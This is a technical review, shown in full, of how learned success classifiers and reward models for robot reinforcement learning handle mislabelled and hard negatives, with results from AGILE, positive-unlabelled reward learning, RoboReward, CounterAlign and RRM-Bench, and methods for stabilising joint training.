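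With larger values of ρ, training started faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. The classifier's accuracy followed the same pattern. With ρ = 25%, both remained stable, and the policy reached a success rate of 99.5%, averaged over five runs. The same reinforcement learning algorithm learned more slowly from the true reward, although it reached 99.9% with an additional training task. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the classifier's early mistakes helped. Its false positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, so the policy received rewards before it could complete an instruction. They did not test this explanation separately.

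AGILE had far more positives than most robot projects. With 8,000 examples of finished states, the policy reached only about 60% success, and the best results required more than 100,000. The classifier learned something general, since the policy did equally well on instructions the researchers held out of training. When they made red squares immovable, success on instructions about red squares dropped from 98% to 52%. Further training with the classifier frozen raised it to 69.3%.

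In a second task, the policy had to arrange blocks into shapes, and the researchers wrote no reward function. People judged 58% of the final arrangements correct. The policy succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

### Measuring the damage

AGILE's results show that the choice of negatives matters, but the states it discarded from the negatives included failures as well as successes. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, isolated the effect of mislabelled successes. They used the environment's true reward to remove every successful attempt from the negatives, a method they call oracle filtering. The policy never receives the true reward, so any improvement over ordinary GAIL must come from removing those successes.

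The experiments used BabyAI, a grid world in which the policy observes only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. In GoToLocal, the policy must go to an object of a given colour and type. In PickupLoc, it must pick up an object, and the instruction may also describe the object's position relative to the starting point. In PutNextLocal, it must put one object next to another. The classifier takes the instruction and the whole attempt as input, and the policy receives its reward at the end of the attempt.

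The full sets of demonstrations contain 125,000 to 354,000 examples, enough for a policy to learn each level by copying the expert's actions. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, with a full set and with 1/64 of it. The method in the last row doesn't need the true reward.

| Method | GoToLocal, 1/64 | GoToLocal, full | PickupLoc, 1/64 | PickupLoc, full | PutNextLocal, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, full |
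|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 67.3% | 99.9% | 65.2% | 100.0% | 26.8% | 99.9% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 98.7% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 26.9% | 94.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| Wrong instructions and done detector | 98.9% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Oracle filtering raised success by 38 to 47 percentage points with few demonstrations, but by only 1.0 to 2.5 points with the full sets. This fits the idea that the classifier relies on quirks of the demonstrations, because quirks are easier to find in a small set. A robot classifier with 80 success images is probably closer to the case with few demonstrations.

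Oracle filtering did not fully solve PutNextLocal, where the success rate was 93.1% with an eighth of the demonstrations and 97.4% with all of them. Mislabelled successes are evidently not the only problem on that level. Another may be that filtering leaves few varied negatives once most attempts succeed.

### Pairing attempts with the wrong instruction

The method in the last row avoids mislabelled successes by changing the instruction. Suppose the policy puts the red cube in the tray as instructed. The program stores the attempt as a negative for a different instruction, such as "put the blue cube in the tray", so the label "failure" is very likely to be correct, however good the policy is. The positives are still expert demonstrations with their original instructions.

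This creates two new loopholes. The classifier no longer trains on the policy's attempts with their real instructions, so the policy may find failures that the classifier wrongly accepts. The classifier may also recognise a wrong instruction from the first image alone. If the instruction mentions a blue cube and there isn't one on the table, the classifier can reject the attempt without considering what the robot did.

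Żołna and colleagues tried to close these loopholes with additional classifiers, whose rewards they averaged with the main one:

- **A done detector** learns to distinguish complete demonstrations from demonstrations cut short, both with the correct instruction. It has to consider whether the task is finished, and its negatives contain no successes.
- **A classifier without instructions** compares the policy's attempts with the expert's. It discourages behaviour unlike the expert's, but brings back the original problem because its negatives include the policy's successes.

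With 1/64 of the demonstrations, wrong instructions alone gave success rates of about 90% on all three levels. The done detector raised these rates to 96.5–98.9%, while the classifier without instructions lowered them to 59.4–85.3%, as expected if mislabelled successes are harmful.

The researchers also tried pairing wrong instructions with expert demonstrations instead of with the policy's attempts. With the full set on PutNextLocal, this reached 53.1% without a done detector, well below ordinary GAIL, and 99.6% with one. In the first case, the policy probably exploited the reward, because the classifier never trains on anything the policy does.

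The results also depend on letting the policy end its own episodes with a "done" action. With an eighth of the demonstrations, removing this option reduced success from over 99% on every level to between 15.9% and 63.8%.

This method works only when the robot has several different instructions. For a single task, Żołna and colleagues suggest training on a larger family of tasks that includes it. Even then, pairing a near-miss with a wrong instruction does not give the classifier a negative example for the correct instruction. Suppose the instruction is "put the red cube in the tray" and the cube ends up on the rim. Pairing that video with "put the blue cube in the tray" teaches the classifier about colour, but not that leaving the cube on the rim is a failure.

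### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

Another approach, positive-unlabelled learning, treats the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures instead of labelling them all as failures. Xu and Denil (2020) applied it to learned rewards in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*.

Let η be the assumed share of successes among the policy's states. If these successes have the same distribution as the positives, the average of any quantity over the policy's states is η times its average over successes plus 1 − η times its average over failures. The program can estimate the first two averages, so it can calculate the third by subtraction. For the penalty −log(1 − D), this gives

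(1 − η) · E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E₊[−log(1 − D)].

The right-hand side needs no labelled failures. The full loss is

L = η · E₊[−log D] + max(−β, E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E₊[−log(1 − D)]).

The first term rewards high scores for the positives. The second estimates the penalty for accepting failures. A true penalty cannot be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising its training images. The limit −β, where β is zero or a small positive number, removes the benefit of doing so. When the estimate falls below the limit, the training program takes a step that raises the estimate.

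The correction works only if η is close to the true share of successes, q. The table compares the correction with ordinary cross-entropy for η = 0.5 and β = 0, assuming that the classifier is perfectly flexible and that the policy's successes look like the positives.

| True share of successes (q) | Ordinary loss: score of a success | Corrected loss: score of a success | Corrected loss: score of a failure |
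|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.99 | up to 0.87 without penalty |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | no failures left |

If η is too low, the best score for a success is η/q, because the correction removes only some of the mislabelled successes. With η = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a success scores 0.2, which is worse than with no correction. If η is too high, the program subtracts too much. In the first row, once the classifier scores successes 0.99, the subtracted term is so large that the classifier can score failures as high as 0.87 without increasing the loss.

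Xu and Denil found both errors when they taught a simulated robot arm to lift a banana-shaped object. The classifier labelled nearly every attempt as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high. The best value was 0.5. They note that η should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed during training. The policy's states come from a replay buffer that also holds early failures, so q rises more slowly than the current success rate, which may explain why a fixed η worked.

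Xu and Denil compared the corrected loss with GAIL on three simulated tasks, with five runs each. Both methods did well at making a two-legged figure walk. On the lifting task, the policy trained with the corrected loss learned faster than GAIL's and came close to the expert's performance. On the harder task of stacking a red cube on a blue one, it reached a much higher peak than GAIL's but did not match the expert. On both lifting and stacking, performance eventually levelled off and declined. Xu and Denil suspect that the fixed η is the cause, although they also point out that many parts of the system change at once.

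The classifiers' outputs on the lifting task help explain the difference. GAIL's classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones, so it was memorising. The corrected classifier kept accepting both groups and rejected known failures. It also accepted a growing share of the policy's states, approaching half by the end. This last result is weak evidence that the classifier was right, because the loss assumes that half of these states are successes.

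A classifier trained with the same loss can also limit exploitation of a separate reward model. Its positives are states with known rewards, and it estimates whether the reward model's prediction for a new state is reliable. If the classifier's score is 0.5 or less, the program sets the reward to zero. In one example, the reward model alone still gave a high reward after the arm had dropped the object, because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. Adding the classifier cut the reward to zero as soon as the gripper left the view.

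### The same correction for InfoNCE

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar correction for contrastive training, where a negative drawn at random may belong to the same class as the match. With K − 1 negatives, the corrected loss is

L = −log [exp f(s⁺, c) / (exp f(s⁺, c) + (K − 1) · g)],

where g estimates the average of exp f over true negatives:

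g = (average of exp f over the drawn negatives − η · average of exp f over positives) / (1 − η).

If the subtraction gives a value below the minimum of exp f, the program sets g to that minimum. In the simplest version, the correction uses the match as its only positive, so the method needs no extra data and only a small code change.

Suppose successes score 2, failures score 0, K is 64 and 10% of the negatives are really successes. Using expected values, the ordinary loss is 2.71. With η = 0.1, the corrected loss is 2.25, the same as if all the negatives were failures. With η = 0.2, it drops to 1.00 because the correction subtracts too much. So a low corrected loss may only mean that η is too high.

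The correction raised classification accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on one image dataset. On another with 100 classes, where accidental matches are rarer, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. Chuang and colleagues also tested the correction on six simulated control tasks. For each task, at least one setting scored higher than the uncorrected method, but no single setting did so on all six, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between three runs. The contrastive loss trained the policy's image features in these tests, but the reward came from the environment, so the results do not show whether the correction would stop the feedback loop.

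*Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that the method assumes a constant η. Xu and Denil's method has the same weakness when the policy is learning. *I-Con* (2025) argues that the corrected formula no longer gives a probability distribution over the candidates, and proposes making the training targets less certain instead of changing the model's probabilities.

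### What to do with the highest-scoring states

All these methods have the same problem that Robinson and colleagues found with hard negatives: the examples most similar to the match are also the most likely to share its class. The states that a success classifier scores highest include the near-misses that are most useful for training it, but also successes that it should not be trained to reject.

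A fixed discard rule cannot separate them throughout training. Suppose the program draws 1,000 of the policy's images. Early in training, 10 show successes, 40 show the cube on the rim and 950 show obvious failures. Later the numbers are 400, 100 and 500. If the classifier ranks successes first and rim images second, discarding the top-scoring images leaves the following negatives:

| Share discarded | Early: successes left | Early: rim images left | Later: successes left | Later: rim images left |
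|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 40 | 390 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal share is 1% early on and 40% later. AGILE's best setting would remove every rim image at both stages. This setting probably worked in the grid world because the classifier could learn the difference between success and failure from easier failures and a large set of positives. On a real robot, it could leave a false positive uncorrected. If the classifier scored rim images above successes, as Robometer did with the wrong drawer, the rule would remove the rim images first, and the policy could go on exploiting them.

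| Treatment of a high-scoring state | If it is a near-miss | If it is a success | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it as a negative | The classifier learns to reject it | The classifier learns to reject successes | Nothing more |
| Discard it | The classifier may go on accepting it | No harm | A suitable share to discard |
| Treat it as unlabelled | The classifier can still learn to reject it | The correction cancels the harm on average | A good estimate of η |
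| Get a label | The classifier learns to reject it | It becomes a new positive | A person or a reliable separate judge |

Using every state as a negative is reasonable early in training, when successes are rare. Later, the unlabelled approach has an advantage over discarding because it keeps the near-misses. But it depends on η and on the policy's successes resembling the positives, and the successes of the policy that always used one corner of the tray did not resemble them.

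Research on text search has directly compared keeping, discarding and relabelling mislabelled negatives. Search models train on questions paired with relevant passages, and their hard negatives are similar passages that nobody has marked as relevant. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two language models to find relevant passages among these negatives. A cheap model checked all of them, and a more accurate one checked the cases it flagged. In the largest dataset, more than half of the training examples had at least one mislabelled passage.

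The researchers then trained two search models on each version of the data. Both did best when the suspect negatives were relabelled as positives. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, averaged over 16 test sets, the smaller model scored 0.508 with the original labels, 0.511 with the suspect negatives removed and 0.515 with them relabelled. The larger model scored 0.504, 0.502 and 0.518. Relabelling helped even though the better language model agreed only moderately with human judges.

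A middle course is to relabel only the clear cases. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for an answer in each passage and rank the answers it finds. A passage that ranks above the original positive becomes another positive. A passage with a lower-ranked answer is ambiguous, so ARHN drops it, and a passage with no answer remains a negative. This combination gave better results than relabelling or dropping alone.

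For a robot, the equivalent would be to add clear successes to the positive examples, drop images where the rim hides the cube's base, and keep confirmed near-misses as negatives. But both search studies used fixed datasets and a judge separate from the model being trained. If a success classifier relabelled its own high-scoring states, it would add its false positives to the positive examples and reinforce the errors that the policy exploits.

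Human labels avoid this circularity. Johannsmeier and Narang collected theirs before training and froze the classifier, so the policy's successes never became negatives. Singh and colleagues had people label high-scoring states during training, which took only tens of labels per task. A team could also use a few human labels to keep η up to date, something Xu and Denil leave for future work. It would need to label a random sample of the buffer, because the highest-scoring states would overstate the share of successes. With 100 labelled states, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points when half are successes. The team could repeat the check as the policy improves.

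## Where hard negatives come from and what each kind teaches

Besides using the policy's own states as negatives, a team can stage failures, pair a successful video with the wrong instruction, edit the video, or collect failed attempts from other policies. These labels are often more reliable than those in joint training, because whoever makes the negative usually knows what is wrong with it. But a classifier learns only the differences in its training examples, and each source supplies different ones.

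| Source | Example for "put the red cube in the tray" | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged near-miss | A person leaves the cube on the rim | Nearly finished versus finished | Failures that nobody thought to stage |
| Swapped instruction | The red cube is in the tray, but the instruction now names the blue one | Whether the outcome matches the words | Clumsy or incomplete attempts |
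| Shortened video | The video stops with the cube in mid-air | Early stages versus late ones | Complete attempts that end badly |
| Reversed video | The gripper takes the cube back out of the tray | Gaining ground versus losing it | Drops and slips |
| Simulated failure | A program shifts the gripper so that it misses the cube | The physical errors the program can produce | Other errors, and real camera images |
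| Natural failure | A policy drops the cube beside the tray | The errors that policies often make | The errors that they rarely make |

### Staged near-misses

Johannsmeier and Narang recorded images of half-inserted and crooked parts before training the policy. As in HIL-SERL, an operator pressed a button to mark successes. Because the operator saw what happened, the label is trustworthy even when an image looks almost exactly like a success.

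Near-misses suit this kind of work because a memory module often stops partway into its slot, and the classifier has to distinguish "nearly in" from "in". The difference must also be visible to the network, which is harder because the system shrinks camera images from 1280 × 720 to 128 × 128 pixels.

Policies trained with this reward inserted the memory module in 98% of trials, averaged over five training runs. With HIL-SERL's original controller and input device, the same protocol reached 88%, so the result depends on more than the classifier. Each classifier is trained for a single task and doesn't learn to use an instruction, so a new task needs a new set of staged failures.

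### Swapping the instruction

General-purpose reward models need negatives for thousands of tasks, but large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, turned successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-5 mini, describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
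2. It plans new instructions for which the same video would deserve 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. The original instruction gets 5.
3. A smaller language model writes the four instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks them against the video and rejects sets with inconsistent scores.

If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" earns 1 point because the robot did nothing relevant. An instruction to put the pepper on the shelf earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. The lower scores therefore rank negatives from easy ones to near-misses.

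Like the wrong-instruction pairing in BabyAI, this forces the model to use the instruction. But the robot in the video always carries out some task competently, so these negatives don't include failures such as a grasp that slips or a cube that rolls off the rim.

### Cutting videos short and playing them backwards

Lee and colleagues also made negatives by cutting successful videos short at early, middle and late points while keeping the original instruction. The shortened videos show the correct object and partial progress, which swapped instructions cannot always provide. But they all come from successful attempts, so none of them looks like a robot that completes the whole motion and leaves the cube on the rim.

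ReWiND, a 2025 reward model that learns progress from demonstrations, trains on videos that play a demonstration forwards to some point and then backwards, with progress labels that rise and then fall. Without such examples, a model could learn to always give later frames higher scores. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that ReWiND also marks only the first frame's position in the sequence, to make this shortcut harder to learn.

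The same survey notes that reversed demonstrations are limited because real setbacks happen forwards in time. In a reversed placement, the gripper closes around the cube and lifts it smoothly out of the tray. In a real drop, the cube falls, bounces and may end up somewhere the demonstration never showed, so a model may recognise the reversed placement but miss the drop.

Simulated failures resemble real accidents more closely. Programs such as AHA and FailSafe create them by disturbing a robot's movements in simulation, and label the results using the exact positions of objects. Liang and colleagues warn that a model can still learn to recognize signs of the disturbance instead of the failure itself, and that the simulator limits how the images look and which kinds of error they show.

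### What the synthetic negatives added

RoboReward's training set contains 45,072 scored examples. Most come from successful demonstrations and negatives made from them. Another 7,337 come from RoboArena, a collection of real policy attempts that people scored. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and measured the average error on the five-point scale:

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
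|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Demonstrations and RoboArena, no synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with swapped instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with swapped instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Across the whole benchmark, training without synthetic negatives was worse than no training, probably because every demonstration in that mixture had the top score of 5 points. The model could therefore learn to give that score to anything that looked like a demonstration. Adding both kinds of synthetic negative corrected this.

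On real policy attempts, however, the synthetic negatives made no useful difference: the error was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. Lee and colleagues conclude that synthetic negatives are necessary for broad generalisation, since RoboArena covers only one type of robot. But the rest of the benchmark comes from demonstrations put through the same swapping and cutting, so part of the gain may come from training on similar examples. Tests on natural failures from the other robots would provide stronger evidence.

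The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini was second at 0.691, but this may understate its error because GPT-5 mini had filtered the synthetic examples. People then checked every test example, but they could not restore those that GPT-5 mini had rejected.

The researchers also used the 8-billion-parameter model as a reward on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned a policy for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data, and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials.

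| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was much more useful than Google's robotics model, which gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. In simulation, too, lower error on recorded attempts correlated with better policies (0.83 across three tasks). But you can't tell from an average error which failures a model accepts. RoboReward also increased wrong-object failures in the drawer experiment described earlier, even though it was trained on swapped instructions.

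### Shortcuts

A classifier can reject a synthetic negative without judging whether the task was completed. Suppose half of a training set consists of successes, the other half has swapped instructions, and half of those instructions name an object that is not on the table. A classifier that only checks whether the named object is present will be right 75% of the time, but it will accept every failed attempt in which that object is present.

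RoboReward's procedure blocks several shortcuts of this kind. New instructions may mention only visible objects, must not describe something already true at the start, and should match the original's style and complexity. The program also corrects spelling in the original instructions. Otherwise, the model could treat a typing error such as "palce dishes" as a sign that a person wrote the instruction and that the video is therefore a success.

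Shortened videos can leak their labels too. A demonstration often ends with the gripper open and moving away, while a shortened one stops in the middle of a movement. A classifier could learn that a withdrawn arm means success, and a policy could then earn reward by withdrawing without finishing the task. One precaution is to cut some successful videos soon after the task is complete and to include failures in which the arm withdraws normally, so that the edit no longer predicts the label.

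A simple test for leaks is to hide the information the classifier is supposed to need. If it can still separate positives from negatives using only the instruction or only the first image, the dataset contains a shortcut. High accuracy on held-out examples doesn't rule out a shortcut when the same procedure produced both the training and test negatives.

### How hard should a negative be?

The easiest negatives teach a trained classifier almost nothing, but using only the hardest can stop it from learning. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin encountered this in *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition network. Their training examples were triplets: a photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. The loss was

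L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α),

where d is the squared distance between the network's descriptions of two photographs and α is the margin by which the stranger should be farther away.

Suppose d(a, p) is 0.5 and α is 0.2. A stranger's photograph at distance 1.5 gives a loss of 0, so the network learns nothing from that triplet. One at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.4. If the network described every photograph identically, all distances would be 0 and the loss would fall to 0.2, but the network could no longer tell people apart. Schroff and colleagues reported that choosing the hardest negatives early in training could cause this collapse. They used semi-hard negatives instead, which are farther away than the matching photograph but still within the margin, here between 0.5 and 0.7.

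Binary cross-entropy can similarly favor a constant output. If a classifier scores successes 0.6 and the hardest negatives 0.8, its loss summed over one of each is 2.12. A constant output of 0.5 would lower that to 1.39. Including easier negatives makes the constant output less favorable, because it would raise the loss on negatives that the classifier already rejects.

Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, chose robot negatives from a middle band of difficulty. Their classifier judges whether a short sequence of actions suits an instruction, not whether the task is finished. For each moment in a demonstration, the program compares the current images and actions with those in demonstrations of another instruction. The similarity of the two instructions at that moment is the highest value of

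(similarity of the images) × (similarity of the actions).

Similarity between instructions depends on what the robot is doing, not on their wording, since a measure based on words would give the same answer at every moment. While the gripper reaches for the red cube, "put the red cube in the bowl" can be just as suitable as "put the red cube in the tray", so it would be a mistake to treat the bowl instruction as a negative. Once the gripper moves towards the tray, the similarity drops and the bowl instruction becomes a useful negative. An instruction to open a drawer might fall below the similarity band throughout.

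The program makes further negatives by swapping the actions instead. When it swaps both the instruction and the actions, the new pair may happen to be correct, so the program treats these pairs as unlabelled and applies a correction like Xu and Denil's. The resulting reward is used to train a policy from recorded demonstrations, without new robot attempts.

The researchers tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes familiar tasks. The table shows their success rates averaged over four groups of tasks, first with objects in new positions and then with a changed task. The third, fourth and fifth rows each add one component.

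| Training | New positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without swaps | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Adding swapped instructions and actions as negatives | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Adding a penalty for extreme classifier scores | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| Adding ambiguous pairs as unlabelled examples | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Full method | 40.8% | 41.0% |

With new positions, most of the improvement came before the researchers added swapped negatives. On changed tasks, the swapped negatives alone hardly helped, and the larger gains came only after the researchers limited overconfidence and added the ambiguous pairs as unlabelled examples. With 100 trials per setting, each average has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

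These results support treating hard examples carefully, but they do not show that the middle band is best, because Kondoh and colleagues did not compare it with random or maximally similar instructions. The upper limit on difficulty should probably depend on how certain the label is. A person who stages a near-miss knows that it failed, so the difference from success can be as small as the camera can resolve. Automatically swapped instructions need a stricter limit, because the most similar ones are also the most likely to be correct, which would make the negative label wrong.

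### Wrong destinations and motion without effect

Natural failures need no editing, but policies produce some kinds more often than others. Liang and colleagues built the benchmark RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of real robot. They marked when each attempt gained or lost progress. Of 1,702 one-second steps in which progress fell, 51% ended a failed attempt and 41% followed a drop or a failed release. Only 3% followed a placement at the wrong destination, and fewer than 1% followed a motion that had no effect. A classifier trained on a random sample of such failures would learn a lot about dropped objects but very little about misplaced ones.

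The benchmark therefore collects rare kinds of failure in three contrast suites, which compare attempts that share a misleading cue but deserve different scores. It adds a suite for missing camera views, which are common in ordinary recordings:

- **Action and effect.** The robot makes the right motion but changes nothing, for example by wiping with an empty gripper.
- **Constraints.** The robot moves the wrong object, uses the wrong destination or skips a required step.
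- **Persistence.** The robot achieves something and then loses it, as when it knocks over a shelf it has just filled.
- **Visibility.** One camera shows the decisive part of the scene and another does not.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general vision-language models. In one test, they took the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores and counted how many had completed the task. In another, they counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the first two suites had a final score at or above the median for completed attempts at the same task.

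| Evaluator | Complete attempts in the top tenth | Failures scored like completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 9% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 6% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 72% |
| Random selection | 47% | not applicable |

The best models are thus good at choosing successful recordings, for instance as training data for another policy, but much less reliable at detecting lost progress. Of the attempts that the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model ranked in its top tenth, 93% were complete, but the model detected only 4% of the steps in which progress fell. Its five-point scale is too coarse to register many changes. Its synthetic negatives may also contribute, since a shortened demonstration never shows progress being undone.

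Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. When the general vision-language models compared the images before and after each step, they detected between 4% and 35% of the 54 falls that followed a wrong placement. When they were given the whole video in order, they detected at most 6%. They responded much more often to drops, which look like setbacks under any instruction, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress until the model checks the destination. Robometer was among the most responsive specialised models, but no specialised model detected more than half of these falls.

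Liang and colleagues argue that swapped instructions teach a model to recognise the task, while a wrong-destination example keeps the instruction and changes one relation in the scene. The two kinds overlap when the swap changes only the destination. For example, a video of a cube going into the left tray, paired with "put the cube in the right tray", is a wrong-destination example. Such narrow swaps seem more useful here than replacing the whole task. Examples of motion without effect are harder to create by swapping instructions, because a successful demonstration always contains the effect. They have to be staged, simulated or found among natural failures.

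Training that helps a model detect one kind of setback may not help it detect others. VLAC-Cut, a model trained on attempts with failures, setbacks and recoveries, had the best balance of correct detections and false alarms for falling progress among the specialised models using one camera. Yet it scored half of the 34 failures like completed attempts, and it detected only 15% of the drops in progress where the robot lost something it had achieved. Those drops came from only seven attempts, so the 15% figure is uncertain.

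### When the camera cannot see the answer

More than a third of the benchmark's videos show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task, or none of it. Of 26 evaluators, 24 were worse at recognising whether progress was rising or falling from a reduced view than from a sufficient one. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant, six of seven general vision-language models classified 55% to 99% of before-and-after comparisons as progress. This partly reflects the test, which forced them to choose between progress and regress. But none of the evaluators had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient.

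Additional negatives cannot solve this problem by themselves. If the rim hides the base of the cube, a success and a failure can produce the same image, and labelling that image "failure" also teaches the classifier to reject the success. Another camera view can distinguish the two. Robo-Dopamine is a reward model with separate inputs for several cameras. All four of its versions improved when they received the other views, and they did better with three synchronised views, one of them a reduced main view, than with a single sufficient view.

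## Methods that keep a jointly trained classifier stable

Training a classifier and a policy together can go wrong even when the labels are correct and the camera view is clear. The classifier may stop recognizing failures that the policy no longer produces, or its output may jump so abruptly from "failure" to "success" that it gives the policy no guidance. The policy also has to learn from rewards that change with every classifier update. Most remedies address one of these problems, and some make another worse.

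### Keeping old negatives

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* tests a remedy for forgetting in experiments with language models. A small "student" model learns to answer prompts like a stronger "teacher", GPT-5 Chat. A discriminator gives each answer a score r, and its loss for two answers to the same prompt is

L = log(1 + exp(r_student − r_teacher)).

The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores much higher. The student's reward is the score of its own answer.

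The standard method compares the teacher only with the current student. The new method also stores recent comparisons in a pool and takes a share ρ of each training batch from it. The negatives then have the distribution

q = (1 − ρ) · π + ρ · h,

where π is the distribution of the current student's answers and h that of the stored ones. Old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator needs no extra computation. The student itself still learns only from fresh answers.

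An optimal classifier's score is the logarithm of a density ratio, as in VICE, so changing the negatives changes the reward. In the paper's example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the opposite. With fresh negatives only, A's reward exceeds B's by log 16, or 2.77. If the stored answers are half A and half B, and ρ is 0.5, the negatives become 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. The reward still favors A, but one unusual batch changes it less.

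The pool also limits forgetting, because the loss on the mixture is at least ρ times the loss on the old comparisons. The cost is bias, since the reward no longer matches the current student exactly. If V is the variance of the estimated reward and B the bias that the pool introduces, the pool makes the reward more accurate when

B² < V_fresh − V_pool.

This condition assumes that training on fresh negatives has no bias of its own. The paper does not measure either side of the inequality, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

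The researchers trained two student models with ρ = 0.5 and had three other language models judge the answers on four sets of prompts. The pool improved the score in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. These combinations share prompts and students, so the 24 results are not independent. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once with the pool and six times without it. This suggests that training was steadier with the pool, although the students trained with and without it were also producing different answers.

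### Old negatives for images

The mixture formula also applies to images, but these experiments used only text, so they don't measure how much a robot would gain. A success classifier's stored negatives also include mislabelled successes. Suppose 60% of the policy's current images show a success, compared with 20% of the stored ones. Mixing the two equally lowers the share of successes among the negatives to 40%, which raises the best score for a success from 0.63 to 0.71. The pool therefore helps here too, as long as the policy was worse in the past.

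VICE-RAQ draws its negative images from all past experience, but Singh and colleagues did not compare this with using only recent images. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for using a large replay buffer. They trained more than 500,000 policies on ten simulated control tasks while varying over 50 design choices, and got the best results by drawing negatives from the largest possible buffer. However, their classifiers received measurements such as joint positions rather than images.

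A large buffer has a drawback when the policy discovers a new way to exploit the classifier. Suppose the rim hides the base of the cube in 10% of the success examples, and the policy suddenly starts producing such images 40% of the time. The best classifier's score for them depends on where the negatives come from:

| Source of negatives | Share of ambiguous images | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 40% | 0.20 |
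| Half latest, half older | 20% | 0.33 |
| Equal shares from 100 rounds | 0.4% | 0.96 |

With the full buffer, the classifier would keep rewarding the exploit for many rounds. The language-model pool avoids much of this delay because it covers only about the last 16 training steps, but it discards anything older. A robot team could combine the two by reserving part of each batch for the latest states and drawing the rest from the whole history.

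### Stale rewards

Most robot systems reuse old experience for the policy as well, because collecting new experience is slow. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the imitation method from Kostrikov and colleagues, needed on average about a tenth as much experience as earlier methods. Like VICE-RAQ, it scores stored steps with the latest discriminator each time it uses them.

In principle, the discriminator's negatives should also match the current policy. The program could give each stored step the weight p_π(s, a)/p_R(s, a), which measures how common the step is under the current policy relative to the buffer. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and the weights can make training noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out and found that the method still worked well.

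Recalculating rewards does not immediately correct the critic, a second network that predicts the total future reward. The critic trains towards the target

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where Q is its own prediction for the next step. In the earlier tray example, the logit reward for a clear success fell from 4.50 to 0.81 as successes became common. If the cube stays in the tray indefinitely and γ is 0.99, the correct prediction falls from 450 to 81. But the first new target is 0.81 + 0.99 × 450, or about 446. Even if the critic matched every target exactly, it would need 69 rounds of updates to close half the gap. During that time, the policy would be learning from predictions based largely on old rewards, which is a good reason to change the classifier slowly.

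### Learning a reward for the end of an episode

Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much a reward's sign can matter by fixing a discriminator's output, D, at 0.5. With the reward −log(1 − D), a simulated one-legged robot received the same positive reward at every step until it fell. It reached about a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations, because staying upright longer earned more reward.

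Their remedy adds an artificial "absorbing" state after the end of each episode, in both the expert's data and the policy's. An extra input to the discriminator is 1 for this state and 0 otherwise, while all the other inputs are set to 0. The discriminator then learns a reward r_end for it, and the return from the last real step becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r_end / (1 − γ).

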